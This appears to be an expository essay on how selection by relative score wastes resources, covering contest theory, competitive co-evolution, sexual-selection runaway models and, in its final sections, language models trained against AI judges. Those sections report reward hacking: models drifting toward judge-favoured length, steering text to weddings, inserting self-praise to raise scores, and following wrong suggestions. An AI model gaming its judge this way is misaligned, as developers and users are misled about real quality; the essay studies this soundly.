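When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, selection by relative score has no extra effect because, as Leininger points out, maximising one's own payoff also maximises one's lead. This applies to two agents that score 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so any excess effort must arise because the score leaves out some downside of effort. Capture-the-flag is closer to this case than to the Tullock contest, because the program chose which agents to copy by their chance of winning. The spite mechanism needs a setting where agents can jointly lose, such as an auction in which bidders pay for every bid.

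Costs can also have no effect on a ranking even when the score includes them. If a program ranks two agents after a single raffle with a prize of 100, the winner comes first unless it spent at least 100 more than the loser. An agent that spends slightly more than its rival is therefore slightly more likely to win and spread, whatever the current level of spending. Spending is limited to 50 each only if the program averages over enough contests for the ranking to reflect expected payoffs.

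### Is it really overspending?

When players together spend more than the prize is worth, economists call it overdissipation. Leininger (2019) argues that the word is misleading because evolution has no outside source of prizes, so organisms can only win what others then can't have. The right comparison is therefore a transfer contest, in which the losers pay for the winner's prize in equal shares. The difference between winning and losing is then *V* + *V*/(*n* − 1), or *nV*/(*n* − 1). Rational players in a transfer contest spend exactly what evolution selects for in an ordinary contest, and their total never exceeds this larger stake. In the example where two players together spend 150, the stake is 200.

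This explains why the spending is so high, and the accounting suits population-based training, where one agent's extra copy takes another agent's place. The spending is still just as wasteful, because a transfer contest only moves value between players and the group still ends up 150 worse off. A developer who pays for the computing time pays the same amount whichever stake an economist compares it with.

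Sano (2006), in *Imitative learning in Tullock contests*, models the copying explicitly. In each period, some players copy whoever earned the most in the previous one, and occasionally a player experiments. In the long run, each player spends *rV*/*n*, as the evolutionary theory predicts. Sano questions whether anyone would behave this way when *r* is above 1, because players would have to copy a leader who is losing money, even though they know they could avoid a loss by spending nothing.

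Sano therefore changes the rule so that players copy the leader only if it at least broke even, and otherwise spend nothing. For *r* up to 1, the result is the same as before. For larger *r*, total spending ends up at either *V* or zero. Sano considers *V* more likely, since players are likely to experiment with spending when nobody is trying to win the prize, but a large entry fee could keep everyone out.

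Accepting the objection rules out spending beyond the value of the prize, but it leaves most of the gap between spending under relative selection and self-interested spending. With two players and *r* = 1, spending under the modified rule is still 100, compared with 50 at the Nash equilibrium. The objection is also weaker for AI agents than for people, because a program that replaces the lowest-ranked agent with a copy of the highest-ranked one does not check whether the highest score is above zero unless a developer adds that condition.

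Even such a condition might not help if it were too lenient. Ireland considers contests in which the highest spender always wins and rules out only bids above the value of the prize, which are certain to lose money. With a pool of two, both players then bid the full value of the prize, and each expects to lose half of it. Average spending is the same as without the limit.

Other changes to the model make overspending more common. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018), players don't know how many rivals they will face. If each player takes part with a fixed probability, the stable effort is still *n*/(*n* − 1) times the Nash effort. If players instead decide whether to pay an entry fee, selection leads them to enter at least as often as self-interested players would, and total spending can exceed the prize for any value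 of *r*, even below 1.

People in laboratory contests often spend more than the Nash level too, and Gu and colleagues cite several experiments in which total spending exceeded the prize. These results support the theory only weakly because people may overspend for other reasons. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, impulsiveness explained more of the overspending than any other factor.

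### When relative selection benefits buyers

Sellers in a market can also face selection by relative score, with a very different result. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, challenged the conjecture, associated with Milton Friedman, that firms survive by maximising profit. A firm large enough to affect the market can give up some profit in a way that harms its competitors more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

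Suppose two sellers each produce 30 units at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units. These outputs are the Nash equilibrium, and each seller earns a profit of 900 at a price of 40. If one seller raises its output to 45, the price falls to 25, and that seller earns 675 while its rival earns 450. As in the contest, the seller that expanded earns less than before but ranks first. When the rival also raises its output to 45, the price falls to 10, which only covers their costs.

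Vega-Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, proved that such a market reaches this outcome in the long run if sellers tend to copy the most successful and occasionally experiment. Economists call it the Walrasian or competitive outcome. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the proof to a wider class of games, including Tullock contests with *r* below 1. Both proofs rely on the fact that a player moving towards the long-run outcome may lower its own payoff but lowers its opponents' payoffs more.

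The sellers in the example lose 1,800 between them, but their customers gain 2,250 from buying more units at a lower price, so relative selection is not wasteful in itself. It is wasteful in a Tullock contest because the extra effort produces nothing, whereas the sellers' extra output goes to people who value it at more than it cost to make.

The result for sellers depends on the sellers being alike. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found that with even a slight difference in costs, theory no longer predicts only the competitive outcome. Instead, the market spends some time at every outcome where all sellers produce the same amount. In their laboratory test, however, the competitive outcome was still a good predictor of what happened.

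## Telling real progress from keeping up with rivals

In the racing example, every agent's win rate stayed at 50%, whether they were all learning to take corners or to block. An agent's win rate against rivals that are also training stays the same if no agent changes, or if they all get worse at the same rate. A rising win rate is also ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or its rivals may have got worse.

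Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, describe graphs of such scores over time as "effectively meaningless". Each point reflects a different set of opponents, so an observer can't tell from the scores alone whether the agents are progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) shows how much a score depends on the opponent. A team of four defenders learned to survive as long as possible against an attacker that was itself learning to design enemy units. After 500 games, the defenders lasted 83 steps on average. A second team, trained for just as long against an attacker that acted at random, lasted 216 steps. The second team scored higher because its opponent was easier. It rarely used the first team's tactics. For example, it spread out to cover several threats in only 13% of games, compared with 93% for the first team.

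### How competitive co-evolution fails

In competitive co-evolution, two or more populations evolve while each is scored on its contests with the others. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) traces much of the interest in this method to a 1990 experiment by the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, alongside lists that were hard for them to sort. The lists became harder as the networks improved, which produced significantly better networks. Later experiments often went wrong in one of three ways.

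**Cycling** means the populations keep returning to the same strategies. It is more likely when strategies beat each other in a circle. Cartlidge and Bullock showed this with two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, each with its own probability of choosing each move. When one population favoured paper, the other evolved towards scissors, which led the first to evolve towards rock. A full cycle took about 40 generations. The players that reproduced were always better against their current opponents, but neither population settled on the best strategy, which is to play all three moves equally often.

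**Overspecialisation** means learning to beat some opponents while neglecting the rest. It is more likely when a task has several separate goals. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, forgetting, in which an agent loses the ability to beat an opponent that its ancestors could beat.

**Disengagement** happens when one population gets so far ahead that it wins every contest. All its members then have perfect scores and all their opponents score zero, so selection can't favor better individuals in either population, and both drift. This usually happens because the task is easier for one side.

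Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge illustrate disengagement with a simple game. Each individual is a string of 100 binary digits, and whichever has more 1s wins. When mutations were equally likely to produce a 0 or a 1, two populations that both started with no 1s drove each other to 100. The researchers then biased the mutations so that 75% of changed digits became 1s in one population and 25% in the other. The populations disengaged, and without selection they would be expected to drift towards 75 and 25 ones. A 100% win rate can therefore mean that learning has stopped.

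The best-known fix is a hall of fame, which saves the best individual from every generation. New individuals compete against these past champions as well as their current rivals. This makes cycling and forgetting less likely, because a strategy that loses to an old champion scores badly. The archive grows with every generation, so some versions keep only the most informative opponents.

Other repairs preserve variety, for example by keeping several separate populations or by having individuals compete only with their neighbours on a grid. A third approach, intended for disengagement, holds back the leading side. In a method called reduced virulence, an individual that wins a share *x* of its contests gets a fitness of

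2*x*/*v* − *x*²/*v*²,

which is highest when *x* equals *v*. If *v* is 1, more wins always bring more fitness. If *v* is 0.5, the fittest individuals are those that win half the time, so their opponents still have something to learn from.

These repairs help keep a race going, but they don't penalize the competitors for the resources they use. If the race is an escalation like the one between forest trees, preventing disengagement could prolong the waste.

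### Playing against a rival's ancestors

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to check for progress after a run ends. They were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, and they saved the best individual on each side from every generation. The best pursuer from generation 5, for example, then plays the best evaders from generations 5, 4, 3 and so on back to 0. The results go into a grid, with darker shading for bigger wins. They called this "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO.

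If the pursuers have made steady progress, they beat all earlier evaders and beat the older ones by more, so the shading changes smoothly across the grid. Regular cycling produces diagonal stripes instead, because a pursuer beats recent evaders but loses to some older ones.

Real grids are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular tartan pattern. None had regular stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that in rock-paper-scissors the tartan pattern can come from either irregular cycling or random drift, though some researchers had taken it as a sign of cycling.

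Even a perfect grid is weak evidence of how agents would do against opponents from outside the run. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress, which is improvement against current competitors, from historical progress against ancient competitors and global progress against new ones. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame, and showed that greater historical progress does not always mean greater global progress. Miconi and Channon report in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that individuals evolved with the hall of fame were better at beating their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances lost to individuals evolved without it. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend testing agents against opponents from independent runs.

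Simione and Nolfi wrote in 2019 that experiments in competitive co-evolution had not yet shown long-term global progress. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge cite a later method by Simione and Nolfi that encouraged continual progress in predator and prey robots. The method splits off temporary sub-populations and brings back the individuals that do well across several of them.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

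Cycling is possible only in some games. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows how to separate the part of a game that allows steady progress from the part that produces cycles. Let φ(*v*, *w*) be agent *v*'s result against agent *w*, which is positive when *v* wins. Agent *w*'s result is then −φ(*v*, *w*).

In a purely transitive game, every agent has a rating *r*, and the result is the difference between two ratings:

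φ(*v*, *w*) = *r*(*v*) − *r*(*w*).

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's results average zero, so its wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. An agent's rating is its average result against the whole population, including a draw with itself.

Here is an example with three agents and invented results:

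| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, which is the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The ratings predict that A will beat B by 1, B will beat C by 1, and A will beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves the cyclic part, a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 3. C's win over A comes entirely from the cyclic part, and a program that replaced A with C because of that win would be copying the agent with the lowest rating.

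*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies this kind of split to training language models on preferences, proves that the split is unique when all agents count equally. The ratings still depend on which agents are in the population. If a second copy of C joins the three agents, A's rating falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 1, making B the top-rated agent even though none of the agents has changed.

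Basic self-play assumes that a game is mostly transitive. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that this assumption becomes better as players get stronger. They separate strength from cycles by sorting strategies into layers. The top layer contains the strategies that players would mix at a Nash equilibrium. Removing those and finding the equilibrium of what remains gives the next layer, and so on. A strategy's layer indicates its strength, and a large layer leaves a lot of room for cycles.

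In samples of strategies from games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, the layers were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle, like a spinning top. The middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each player first uses its stones to spell out an identification number, and a prearranged list then determines which player loses on purpose. Nobody would play Go like this, but a learning program could get stuck among weak strategies that beat each other in a cycle.

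This helps explain why training against many opponents works. In one test, Czarnecki and colleagues started with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost all the experiments on games that people play.

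### Why a transitive gain can still be positional

Suppose the faster of two agents always wins, and speed has no use outside the contest. A faster agent then beats its current rivals, their ancestors and any slower agent it has never met. There are no cycles, and the agent has not overfitted to particular opponents. But if speed takes resources, it is still a positional trait.

A positional trait can fit the transitive formula exactly. Suppose agents *v* and *w* have amounts *x*ᵥ and *x*𝓌 of a trait, and each unit of lead is worth *k*. The benefit to *v* is *k*(*x*ᵥ − *x*𝓌), or *kx*ᵥ − *kx*𝓌. This is the difference between the two agents' ratings, if each agent's rating is *k* times its amount of the trait. The formula leaves out the resources the trait uses up, because it describes only how agents do against each other.

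If we applied Cliff and Miller's method to the forest model, the grid of contests would show perfect progress, because a 20-metre tree would shade its 10-metre ancestors and a 10-metre tree would shade its own ancestors. But the trees have less energy left for seeds as the forest grows taller.

Cycling is a different kind of waste. It uses computing time during training, but an agent that switches from rock to paper doesn't need more resources to play. A developer therefore has to check separately whether an agent's improvement carries over to other opponents and whether it is useful when there are no opponents.

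### Four measurements

Taken together, these problems suggest measuring four things at intervals during training:

1. **Score against current rivals.** This shows whether the agent is keeping up. A score near 0% or 100% also warns of disengagement.
2. **Score against fixed, held-out rivals.** These are opponents that took no part in the training and never change. A rising score means that the agent is doing more than cycling or adapting to its own training partners.
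3. **Score on a task with no rivals.** This shows whether what the agent learned is useful outside the contest.
4. **Cost per unit of useful output.** This shows whether the agent is using more resources to do the same work.

The racing agents from the first section show why all four are necessary. Suppose a ten-lap race takes 8 litres of fuel, plus 2 more if the agent blocks its rivals. The scores against held-out rivals are also invented.

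| Stage | Win rate against current rivals | Win rate against held-out rivals | Lap time on an empty track | Fuel per lap in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 50% | 100 seconds | 0.8 litres |
| All have learned to take corners well | 50% | 80% | 80 seconds | 0.8 litres |
| All have also learned to block | 50% | 90% | 80 seconds | 1 litre |

The first measurement misses both changes. The second detects both but makes blocking look like progress. The third shows that only cornering made the agents faster, and the fourth shows that blocking increased their fuel use by a quarter. Like blocking, a positional trait typically raises the score against held-out rivals, doesn't improve performance on the task without rivals, and uses more resources.

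A task without rivals can miss skills such as negotiation, so a developer may also need a task with cooperative partners. A developer who measures a trait's resource use only when the agent is alone may underestimate it. A racing agent that blocks only when another car is near would use no extra fuel on an empty track, just as some plants grow extra roots only when they have neighbours. The developer should also count the computing time that went into learning the trait, since a trait can take a lot of computing time to learn even if it takes little to use.

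### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest recent tests of whether an arms race produces general improvement. Its method, named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. The memory is typically a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. A warrior can attack by writing an invalid instruction into a cell that its opponent is about to execute. It can also copy itself to other parts of the memory.

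The process begins with a single warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and alters existing ones, and the program keeps those that do best in battle against the first warrior. The winner becomes the second champion. The program then evolves a third warrior to fight the first two, and so on, without changing earlier champions.

Within each round, the program groups warriors by how many threads (parallel processes) they start and how much of the memory they use. It keeps the best warrior in each group so the search doesn't settle too early on one design. When Kumar and colleagues removed this step, the warriors performed significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

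The score is purely relative. In a battle between *N* warriors, the program gives out a fixed total of *N* points evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share them equally. In a duel, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and its opponent gets 0.5. Warriors lose no points for the memory or threads they use.

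Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors in single rounds, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. Collectively, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human-written ones, but on average a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28%. Most had overspecialised in their one training opponent.

The researchers then did 96 independent runs with many rounds each. They measured a warrior's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in duels without training against them. Average generality rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4%.

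Kumar and colleagues also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Raising the number from one to ten reduced cycles in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 77%, which supports using a hall of fame. But warriors became more general even when they faced only the latest champion and cycles were common, so a run can cycle and make progress at the same time, as one would expect in a game with both transitive and cyclic parts.

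Kumar and colleagues also found that, as the rounds went on, warriors from independent runs became more alike in their results against each human-written opponent, though their code remained just as varied. They liken this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes, through different genetic changes. The effect was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs.

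Convergence can happen whether there is one particularly good way to play or several. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, evolved simulated predators and prey and also used a hall of fame. When they selected only for winning, 23 of 30 runs typically settled on predators that drove around at full speed until they saw the prey and then chased it. When they also rewarded new behaviour, they found other predators of similar quality, including some that waited by a wall for the prey to pass. In Core War, the rise in generality is therefore stronger evidence of progress than the convergence.

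*Digital Red Queen* covers the first two of the four measurements. Warriors compete against past champions during training and against held-out human-written warriors afterwards. The main results don't include a task without rivals or a measure of resources used per unit of output. Warriors have no task apart from fighting, so the third measurement would need a new one, such as finishing a calculation while random faults corrupt the memory.

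A search for positional traits could start with threads. The best warriors tended to start many of them, because an opponent has to stop every thread to win. But the machine executes only one instruction per warrior at each step, so each additional thread slows down that warrior's other threads. If every warrior starts more threads, all of them may become slower and harder to crash without any gaining on the rest. We can't tell from the existing scores whether this happens, because they don't measure how much work a warrior could do with fewer threads and no attackers.

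### Cost and absolute performance in other recent studies

In Hill's game of attack and defence, a defender uses 5 units of energy to move, 10 to shoot and 200 to use a special ability. Hill mainly compares survival times and tactics, but the same set-up could also be used to measure how much energy defenders use for each step they survive. If trained defenders used more energy than untrained ones against the same fixed attacker and survived no longer, their new tactics would be wasteful, at least against that attacker.

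When a game has a known solution, competing agents can still be given an absolute score. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, evolved strategies for rock-paper-scissors and for versions with 100 and 1,000 moves. Their method scores each individual partly against current opponents and partly against a saved individual that changes only occasionally. They then measured how far the final strategies were from the known equilibrium, a distance that does not depend on who else is playing.

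With three moves, the final distance was 0.0005, compared with 0.088 for the same evolutionary method without the saved individual. With 1,000 moves, the advantage almost disappeared (0.0108 against 0.0114), and an older method that trains against mixtures of earlier strategies beat both, at 0.0011. Within each version of the game, all the methods had the same budget of evaluations, so the results also compare their training efficiency.

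## Judges and performers that change together

A male long-tailed widowbird in breeding plumage has tail feathers about half a metre long, but wings of only about 15 centimetres. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Males with shortened tails held their territories just as long, so the long tail seemed to help only with attracting females.

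Sexual selection, which is selection through mating success, is a second source of waste. The tallest tree in a forest gets the most light whatever the other trees are like, but a male widowbird must be chosen by females, the judges, whose taste can also evolve. Males also compete for a limited number of females, so a long tail is a positional trait if females compare males with one another.

### Fisher's runaway

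The biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 how a trait and the taste for it could drive each other to extremes:

1. Some females prefer males with slightly longer tails. The preference may be useful at first, for instance because those males survive better.
2. Their sons tend to inherit the long tails and their daughters the preference. Each child carries genes for both, so the two sets of genes become associated in the population.
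3. Long-tailed males father more offspring. Because these males also tend to carry genes for the preference, the preference spreads with the tails.
4. A stronger preference makes an even longer tail worth having, and tails can grow past the length that is best for survival.

A female that follows the fashion is not making a mistake, because her sons will have to attract females with the same taste.

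UC Santa Cruz's *Runaway Sexual Selection* illustrates the first steps with organisms that have one gene for the ornament and one for choosiness. Half the males have the ornament. Half the females are choosy and mate only with ornamented males, while the others mate at random. Ornamented males therefore get three-quarters of the matings. On average, each ornamented male mates 1.5 times as often as the average male, and each plain male mates half as often.

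Suppose each offspring inherits each gene from either parent with equal probability, and the two genes are not associated at first. In the next generation, 62.5% of offspring carry the ornament gene. The choosiness gene is still at 50% overall, but 55% of the offspring with the ornament gene carry it, compared with 42% of the others. When ornamented males again father more than their share of offspring, choosiness rises to just over 51%, although being choosy has not given any female more offspring.

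Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a model of this two-gene kind in 1982. Such a model can show the preference spreading with the ornament, but *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004) points out that it cannot produce a true runaway. According to *Beauty beacon* (2023), the process soon stops, either because every male has the ornament or because the ornament's drawbacks balance its appeal.

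### Lande's condition for a runaway

Russell Lande's 1981 model lets the trait and the preference vary continuously, with many genes affecting each. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, extended it to species in which females have a version of the male trait, and found the same condition for a runaway. Let *z* be the average male tail length and *y* the average preference, here meaning how much longer than average the females' favourite tail is. In each generation,

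change in *z* = ½ × *G* × *β*

change in *y* = ½ × *B* × *β*.

*G* is the genetic variance in tail length, *B* is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, and *β* is the overall selection pressure on tail length. The factors of ½ appear because only one sex expresses each trait. Nothing selects for the preference directly, so it changes only because of *B*.

For this kind of preference, the pressure on tails is

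*β* = *y*/*ν*² − (*z* − *θ*)/*ω*².

The first term is the females' pull towards longer tails, which is stronger when *ν*, the deviation they tolerate from their favourite, is smaller. The second is natural selection's pull back towards *θ*, the best length for survival, which is stronger when *ω* is smaller. The two balance when *y* = *α*(*z* − *θ*), where *α* = *ν*²/*ω*². This equation describes a line of possible equilibria, because a strong enough preference can sustain a tail of any length.

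The line is unstable, and a runaway follows, if

*B*/*G* > *α*.

*Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives an equivalent condition, that *B*/*G* multiplied by the strength of sexual selection must exceed the strength of natural selection. This means the preference has to grow faster than natural selection's resistance to longer tails.

As an example with invented figures, let the best length for survival be 20 centimetres and the current average 25. Females prefer tails 3 centimetres longer than average, though 2 would be enough to balance natural selection. With *G* = 20, *ν*² = 200 and *ω*² = 500, *β* is 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.005 and *α* is 0.4. The average tail grows by ½ × 20 × 0.005 = 0.05 centimetres in one generation, whatever the covariance. What happens to the excess preference, which starts at 1 centimetre, depends on *B*:

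| Covariance *B* | *B*/*G* | Preference after one generation | Excess over the balancing level | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 cm | 0.98 cm | Tails settle at 27.5 cm |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.01 cm | 0.99 cm | Tails settle at 30 cm |
| 12 | 0.6 | 3.03 cm | 1.01 cm | Growth accelerates, with the excess doubling about every 70 generations |

Tails can become wastefully long without a runaway, which happens only in the third row. In the first row, the females' taste is fixed, and tails still end up 7.5 centimetres longer than is best for survival. In the second, the taste changes with the trait, which adds another 2.5 centimetres before the process stops.

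If females simply prefer longer-than-average tails, their target moves as the tails grow. If they have a fixed ideal length in mind, Lande and Arnold's threshold is *α* + 1, or 1.4 in the example, so a runaway needs a much stronger association. This second case gives some force to one objection to Fisher's idea, which is that a female should never want a more extreme male than other females do, since her sons need only match the prevailing taste and natural selection favours shorter tails.

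### How likely is a runaway?

In simulations for *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display both escalated until they reached the program's numerical limit, as long as neither reduced survival or reproduction. If choosing a mate does reduce a female's survival or reproduction, Mead and Arnold explain, the line of equilibria can collapse to a single point, sometimes with no ornament. Later models they review still allow runaways and endless cycles of exaggeration and decline. They suspect that stable outcomes are the most common in nature, because a runaway requires more extreme genetic values. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* partly supports this, since the genetic values that arose in simulation under one of its preference models never met Lande's condition.

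Changing preferences can also make a population's traits evolve in no particular direction. In Miller and Todd's *Evolutionary wanderlust* (1993), 100 simulated individuals each had two traits and an inherited preference for mates that differed from their parents in some direction. The population often moved towards the traits natural selection favoured but seldom stayed there for long.

Field evidence supports one part of the theory. Day notes that researchers have found a positive genetic correlation between male trait and female preference in many species. But the same correlation can arise when the trait gives females useful information, so it can't show that a preference is arbitrary.

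### Displays that carry information

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that females prefer some ornaments because they are a burden. Under this handicap principle, a male that survives with a huge tail must be in good condition. Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, each male's display depends on his quality, and females infer quality from the display. If an extra unit of display harms a weak male more, relative to what he gains, than it harms a strong one, the model has a stable outcome in which better males display more and females judge them correctly.

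A simplified version shows how the loss of fitness from displaying keeps the display a reliable sign of quality. Suppose males range in quality from zero upwards. A display of size *s* lowers the fitness of a male of quality *q* by *s*/*q*, and being taken for quality *p* by females raises it by *p*. At the stable outcome, each male displays *q*²/2. A male of quality 2 displays 2, losing 1 and gaining 2, while a male of quality 4 displays 8, losing 2 and gaining 4. If the weaker male copied the larger display, he would lose 4 and gain 4, so his net benefit would fall from 1 to 0.

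The females in this example learn exactly what they need to know, but every male gives up half of what their approval is worth to him. If females could see quality directly, they would make the same choices and the males would give up nothing. Prospect's *Waste is good* makes the same point about peacocks, which would be better off as a species if they put no energy into their tails, although any individual that stopped would be worse off. An informative display is wasteful to the extent that the same information could be conveyed reliably with fewer resources.

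In *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, Cronk stresses that honest signals do not always take much effort or risk to produce, and that the effort and risk of signalling do not always keep signals honest. A signal can be reliable because it is physically hard to fake. So a display that takes great effort or risk is not necessarily informative.

To tell a pure runaway from an informative display, a biologist can test whether attractive males' offspring, including their daughters, are healthier, and whether the same ornament burdens weak males more than strong ones. Andersson's widowbird experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, because a glued-on tail would attract females whether they liked long tails for their own sake or used them as a sign of health. The two processes can also operate together. Mead and Arnold found that a runaway was possible in every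 type of model they reviewed, including those where the ornament indicates genetic quality.

*Beauty beacon* describes two puzzles that bear on whether ornaments are informative. The first is that closely related species often have very different male ornaments, which is easier to explain if tastes are partly arbitrary. The second is the lek paradox, named after the gatherings where males of some species display. If females always choose the best males, the genetic differences between males should eventually disappear, leaving females with no reason to be choosy. One proposed answer is that ornaments depend on overall condition, and so many genes affect condition that mutation keeps creating new differences. Some biologists think anyone who claims that a display is informative should have to prove it. *Darwin Versus Wallace* sets out this view, which treats the Lande and Kirkpatrick models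 as the null hypothesis for mate choice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the theory of costly displays to people in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humour, music and art may have evolved partly to show off mental abilities. Bostrom considers whether competition would preserve such activities if future minds could prove their abilities with fewer resources, for example by letting others inspect their minds directly. That would save resources but could remove much of what people value in life, so a display that is wasteful in competition may still be worth having.

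### AI judges with fixed tastes

Language models also compete for a judge's approval during training. When a task has no answer key, developers often score responses with another language model or a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences. If the judge stays the same, this resembles the first row of the table. The model moves towards whatever the judge overrates until it reaches the point the judge scores highest or something else holds it back. This is ordinary proxy exploitation, which simulated audiences with fixed tastes can also produce.

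*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from OpenAI, where a team accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model that scored positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party.

In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a language-model judge preferred the shorter response in 68% of a set of training pairs. A model trained on the judge's choices produced responses with a median length of 75 characters, though the prompt asked for about 300. Adding a term to the training objective that kept the model close to the preferred examples raised the median to 213.

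*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the opposite drift, toward longer responses. On a benchmark of legal and financial questions, average lengths that started at about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens (word fragments) grew to about 4,900, close to the cap of 5,000. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of responses were cut off at the cap. This happened with every judge tested on that benchmark, so it may have come from the shared training set-up rather than from what the individual judges rewarded. Either way, the extra length uses computing time, and a response cut off before its conclusion provides little benefit in return.

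*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how digital environments respond to an agent, warns that the model can raise the score a judge gives it by inserting phrases that praise its own prediction. The developers base part of the reward on fixed rules that such phrases cannot affect.

Judges that reason before scoring may help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with non-reasoning judges exploited those judges severely. With reasoning judges, the models' scores from a separate, stronger judge also rose. But that judge was also a language model, so it may have shared some of the training judges' weaknesses.

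A trait can spread even when the judge is fixed and accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each training prompt included another person's suggested answer. When at least half of these suggestions were right, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Agreeing with the suggestion had coincided with answering correctly during training, so training reinforced both.

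Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation from evolutionary biology to describe how training changes a trait's average level. For a trait that can be read from a response, the change equals the covariance between the trait and how much training raises each response's probability. The female widowbird's preference for long tails is a better match for the unrewarded trait than the tail itself, which is the comparison they make. Longer tails raised mating success in Andersson's study, whereas in Lande's model nothing rewards the preference, which rises only through its covariance with the tail.

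### Judges that follow the performer

A runaway requires the judge's standard to shift towards a trait because the performers have more of it. Public votes could work this way. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In 2024 its operators found that length and formatting influenced votes, and that adjusting for them changed the rankings. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second, while the public version ranked far lower. Both cases show developers or models benefiting from voters' existing tastes, but neither shows that those tastes changed.

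In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that users' preferences may drift towards what models already do. To test what could follow, they gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Under ordinary imitation, traits mostly persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs on free-form documents, only 12 amplified the trait. In another experiment, a trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26.

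The results changed when Roe and colleagues simulated users who always prefer the most recent model. They trained each model to favour its predecessor's responses over the original model's, and carried the trained weights forward. Traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, and average sentence length collapsed in at least one run. Amplification mostly vanished when every cycle restarted from the original weights. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a runaway, because the preferred style changes along with the model's own. But Roe and colleagues built the changing preference into the experiment, so the result shows what such a preference would do but not how often real users have one.

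In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own responses and learns from the grades, so judge and performer change together by design. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple form in which a response's score is the logarithm of the probability the current model gives it. Training that makes a response more likely therefore also raises its score in the next round. This positive feedback can be useful if the model's more likely responses are also its better ones.

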